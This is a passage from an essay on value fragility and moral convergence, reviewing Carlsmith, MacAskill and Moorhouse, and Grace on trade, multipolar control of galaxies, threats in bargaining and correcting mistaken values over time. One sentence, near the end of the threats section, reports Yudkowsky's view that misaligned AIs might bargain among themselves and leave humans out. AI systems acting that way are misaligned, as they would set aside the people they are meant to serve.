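Perhaps everyone would come to share the same values if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith separates this claim from value fragility, because it can be true or false whether or not value is fragile. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about whether endless repetition is worthwhile, but would both reject it after enough thought. Even if value were extremely fragile, they would have nothing to fear from each other's considered ideals. Now suppose Alice will always prefer scholarship and Bob will always prefer music, but each considers the other's favourite 99% as good as their own. They would still disagree after reflection, but the disagreement would hardly matter. The alarming conclusion requires both that people's values still differ after reflection and that the remaining differences matter a lot. Carlsmith guesses that slightly different versions of one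 person would often reach the same values, and wouldn't be surprised if other people's ideal futures turned out to be pretty great.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are less hopeful about agreement in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*. People have done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more, just as two walkers who set off from the same spot in different directions are still close together after 10 metres but may be far apart after 100 miles. Some of today's agreement also comes from social pressure. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, when its president reported a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

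MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument is a dilemma. If there are moral facts, they may be so alien that people aren't moved by them, or prefer not to learn them. If there are no moral facts, nothing makes people with different starting points converge. To converge, even two convinced classical utilitarians would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences is best, and on which kind of brain or computer produces it most efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. Superintelligent advisers could correct mistakes of fact and logic, but people might ignore the rest of their advice. For example, someone may suspect that after ages of reflection they would no longer give their partner special treatment, and still buy their partner a birthday present.

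The haystack comparison depends on the earlier claim that the target is narrow. The two utilitarians don't need to pick the same experience if each one's favourite is almost as good by the other's standard.

Great wealth might make people more altruistic, since most selfish wants are soon satisfied. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this would have some effect, but they note that billionaires give away about 6% of what their wealth could earn. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year. Some selfish wants, such as a wish to collect galaxies, may also have no natural limit.

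If the target is very narrow, it is hard to maintain the view, held by many people, that humans would converge on the same values as one another but not as AIs or aliens. Shared human nature is too imprecise to lead everyone to such a narrow target, so something else would have to, such as the strength of the arguments or the nature of good experiences. That could guide an AI too. Someone who relies on convergence to escape Carlsmith's conclusion about humans therefore has some reason to be more hopeful about AIs.

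If nobody converges, each person seems to have a reason to seek power. In reply, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that someone who starts with a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold might raise the future's value, by their own standard, from a hundred-millionth to a millionth of the maximum. If many kinds of minds would converge, and a surviving civilization would achieve 10% of the best feasible value, then raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would gain just as much. They think a person who devoted their life to the problem could raise it by more. The comparison assumes that convergence isn't much less likely than non-convergence, and that the best future matters equally in both cases.

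### Many optimizers in place of one

People have never had to agree on what to do with the universe. Carlsmith observes that laws, checks and balances and rival powers keep us from finding out what our neighbours would do as dictators. On this view, the danger comes less from Bob's values than from the total control we imagine him having.

Sharing control may not help Alice, though. Carlsmith also defines a multipolar version of value fragility, which says that if many agents optimize the future for slightly different values, none of them exactly Alice's, the result will still be nearly worthless to her. If one owner fills a share of the galaxies with paperclips, another with staples and a third with thumbtacks, Alice is no better off than with paperclips alone. If her values are linear in resources, a universe divided into equal shares is worth the average of what each owner's plan would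 be worth to her if it filled the whole universe, and adding more owners of the same sort doesn't raise that average.

Dividing the galaxies among many owners can help Alice if some of them might use their share well. Suppose each potential owner has an independent 1% chance of using galaxies in a way Alice considers excellent and otherwise produces nothing she values. A single ruler gives her a 1% chance of an excellent future. With 1,000 owners, the chance that at least one turns out well is 99.996%. If a few million galaxies are enough to satisfy Alice, she is almost certain to be satisfied. If her values are linear, she can expect 1% of the maximum either way. But the multipolar claim is about cases where nobody shares her exact values, and if only an exact match produces anything she values, 1% per owner may be far too high.

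Many people still feel safer with multiple powers than with one. They may imagine that rivals would limit each agent to 90% of what it could otherwise achieve, short of the extremes where the agents' values diverge. Carlsmith had trouble finding a convincing example of this, and noted that the most an agent can get always depends on its options. Another possible reason is that agents who have to live together create something healthier than a patchwork of private domains. One reader suggested that this is because agents who need cooperation reward considerate behaviour, and because varied viewpoints make it less likely that everyone overlooks something important. Both mechanisms work on Earth, but they would be weaker among owners of distant galaxies who never need anything from one another.

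Another reader objected that if adding agents with different values is dangerous, ordinary population growth should be bad for everyone already alive. Yet a world of 800 million people doesn't seem better for its inhabitants than one of 8 billion, even though each person in the smaller world would have a larger share of the power. A third reader replied that everyday life is not the extreme case, since practically nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere and most people care about each other to some extent. The first reader answered that even selfish people trade and obey laws because they benefit from doing so. Either way, the example shows that people with different values can benefit from one another while they share surroundings and need each other's work, but it is weak evidence about someone who can fill galaxies without help.

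Caring about other people could make a difference even then. Bob's values may include a wish that Alice get what she wants, whatever that is, so optimizing for his values also takes hers into account. In the words of one reply, "The tails don't come apart when they're tied together." How well this works depends on what Alice wants. Suppose Bob gives a weight of 0.99 to his own ideal and 0.01 to hers, with each measured from 0 to 1. If both ideals are linear in resources, a galaxy always adds 99 times as much to his total when used for his ideal as when used for hers, so she gets nothing. If one galaxy out of 20 billion is enough to satisfy her, giving it to her takes about 0.00000000005 from his total and adds 0.01, so she gets everything she wants.

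This is a plausible reason for premise 4 to fail among humans, since Bob's errors can then determine how most of the universe is used without depriving Alice of much. The premise could also fail for other optimizers. Designers could give an AI some concern for what others want, and a civilization could add such a concern to its ethical theory, though pure hedonism doesn't include one.

### When groups can trade

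Groups can trade even if they don't care about each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider trade the most likely route to a mostly great future if the target is narrow. For this to work, some people, perhaps as few as one in a million, must hold the correct theory, act on it and have something to offer. Trade works best when groups want different things. For example, they may prefer different places or natural resources, differ in patience, or disagree about how much risk to accept.

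In one example, most people want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a minority are total utilitarians who want to use every galaxy. Suppose the majority owns 99% of each of the 20 billion galaxies and the minority owns 1%. The majority's theory counts only the share of the Milky Way that becomes a common-sense utopia, so resources in other galaxies add no value under it. Under the minority's theory, value grows in proportion to resources. The minority therefore offers its 1% of the Milky Way in exchange for the majority's 99% of every other galaxy.

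| | Value to the majority | Value to the minority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the trade | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| After the trade | 1 | 0.99999999995 |

The minority gets a hundred times as much as before, and the majority gains as well, but only if the majority cares almost nothing about distant galaxies. If those galaxies hold a tenth of the total value on the majority's theory, the last 1% of the Milky Way is worth 0.009 of that total, and the majority will give up at most 9% of the distant galaxies to get it. The minority then ends up with at most 10% of them.

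*Stratified utopia*, a proposal on the discussion site LessWrong, also divides resources by distance, with those near Earth going to familiar values and the distant galaxies to more exotic ones. One participant in the discussion expected the distant galaxies to be split among many competing long-term values. Trade with people who are soon satisfied doesn't settle that competition. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that if one person in 1,000 is altruistic, about one in 100 of those with linear preferences will be. The others with linear preferences might want copies of themselves or monuments. If the true theory is linear, its followers might then own only about 1% of the distant galaxies before they start trading with other linear groups.

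Two groups with linear values can still gain from what MacAskill and Moorhouse call hybrid goods. If one values bliss and the other wisdom, they could create beings who are both blissful and wise. Suppose each group owns half the galaxies, and the hybrid achieves a fraction h of the best possible value per galaxy by both standards. Filling every galaxy with the hybrid gives each group h of the maximum total value, compared with 0.5 if they divide the galaxies, so both gain if h is above 0.5 and can at most double their value.

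People with similar theories may have less room for such a deal than people with different ones. Two groups that each want to spend everything on worshipping a different god may find no activity that satisfies both, though either could reach an agreement with environmentalists. Two groups of hedonists who disagree slightly about the best pleasure could have the same problem, because they want the same galaxies for incompatible purposes.

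Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a trade that can achieve much more among people with linear values. Imagine a million people who each own a galaxy. Each owner can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, which are worth 1,000 to them and nothing to anyone else. Or they can fill it with something everyone values a little, such as flourishing civilizations, which is worth 1 to every person. Each person gets 1,000 if they all choose simulations and a million if they all choose the shared good.

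But anyone who breaks the agreement does better still, with 999,999 from the others and 1,000 from their own simulations. A contract that needs everyone's signature fails if one person refuses, and if 90% is enough, each person can hope that the others will contribute. People might even alter themselves to stop caring about the shared good, to avoid being asked to contribute. Forethought therefore prefers governments that tax people to fund such goods, with power spread widely enough for the gains to be large. This trade also makes a shared mistake worse. If everyone slightly values the same worthless experience, the agreement fills a million galaxies with copies of it, when each would otherwise have been used differently.

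### Threats and other obstacles

Bargaining can also make things worse. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless he gives her resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the world contains suffering that nobody wanted for its own sake. If he gives in, he has fewer resources for what he values. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied threats in depth and little public research exists, partly because writing about threats may encourage them. Assuming trade otherwise works well, they judge the prospects for a mostly great future as follows.

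| The true theory | Some threats carried out | No threats carried out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upper limit, goods and bads joint, bads not much weightier | Likely | Likely |
| Upper limit, goods and bads joint, bads much weightier | Unlikely | Likely |
| Upper limit, goods and bads separate | Unlikely | Likely |
| No upper limit, bads not much weightier | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| No upper limit, bads much weightier | Unlikely | Uncertain |

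Without threats, trade helps most with theories that put an upper limit on value. For example, a minority who care about digital minds could pay everyone else to treat those minds well. But if the theory counts goods and bads separately, a tiny amount of deliberate misery can cancel most of the gains from trade. For theories without an upper limit, the outlook is uncertain even without threats, because it depends on finding hybrid goods, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is unlikely when theories are linear.

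Other obstacles depend on who bargains and when. If only a few people hold power, perhaps none of them holds the correct theory. A majority might ban something that only a minority values, even if that minority would have given up a great deal to keep it. People who are still fairly poor may trade away their claim to distant galaxies for comforts they can enjoy now, but may want the galaxies once they are rich. And trade protects only those who have something to offer. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky expects misaligned AIs to be so much stronger than humans that they might bargain with one another and leave humans out.

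### Whether corrections can keep up

So far each group's values have stayed fixed while the groups divided up the universe, but Grace suggests looking at how mistakes change over time. If an AI doesn't take over suddenly, people can go on modifying it, changing its role and building new systems. It then matters whether people correct its errors faster than those errors gain influence. Grace points out that the world is already full of individuals, companies and political processes whose aims differ from broad human values, and that laws, social pressure and campaigners push back against them.

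Suppose a mistaken theory governs 1% of important decisions, and its influence would grow by 30% a year if nobody resisted. In a crude model where corrections remove a fixed share of that influence each year, a small difference in that share has a large effect.

| Influence removed each year | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | The theory governs half of all decisions after about 25 years |
| 20% | The theory governs half of all decisions after about 100 years |
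| 25% | Its influence shrinks by 2.5% a year |

Grace thinks these are empirical questions that few people have analysed, and doesn't find it obvious that correction would come too late. How quickly an error is corrected or becomes permanent doesn't depend directly on how far the theory is from the truth. A slight error may be disastrous if it becomes permanent before people can correct it, and may do more harm than a serious one they reverse quickly.

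Corrections also require someone who objects to the mistake. Other people can raise objections that a civilization would never reach by following its own theory, which is a stronger reason for sharing power than the hope that divided galaxies will average out well. But critics correct a theory toward their own values, which may also be mistaken. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that much past moral progress came from people who protested and went on strike against their own mistreatment. Chickens can't do this, though humans slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Engineers could design digital minds to enjoy their servitude, and people who never exist can't complain about being left out. Nobody would complain in a universe of hedonium either, so any objection would have to come before the hedonists finished converting it.
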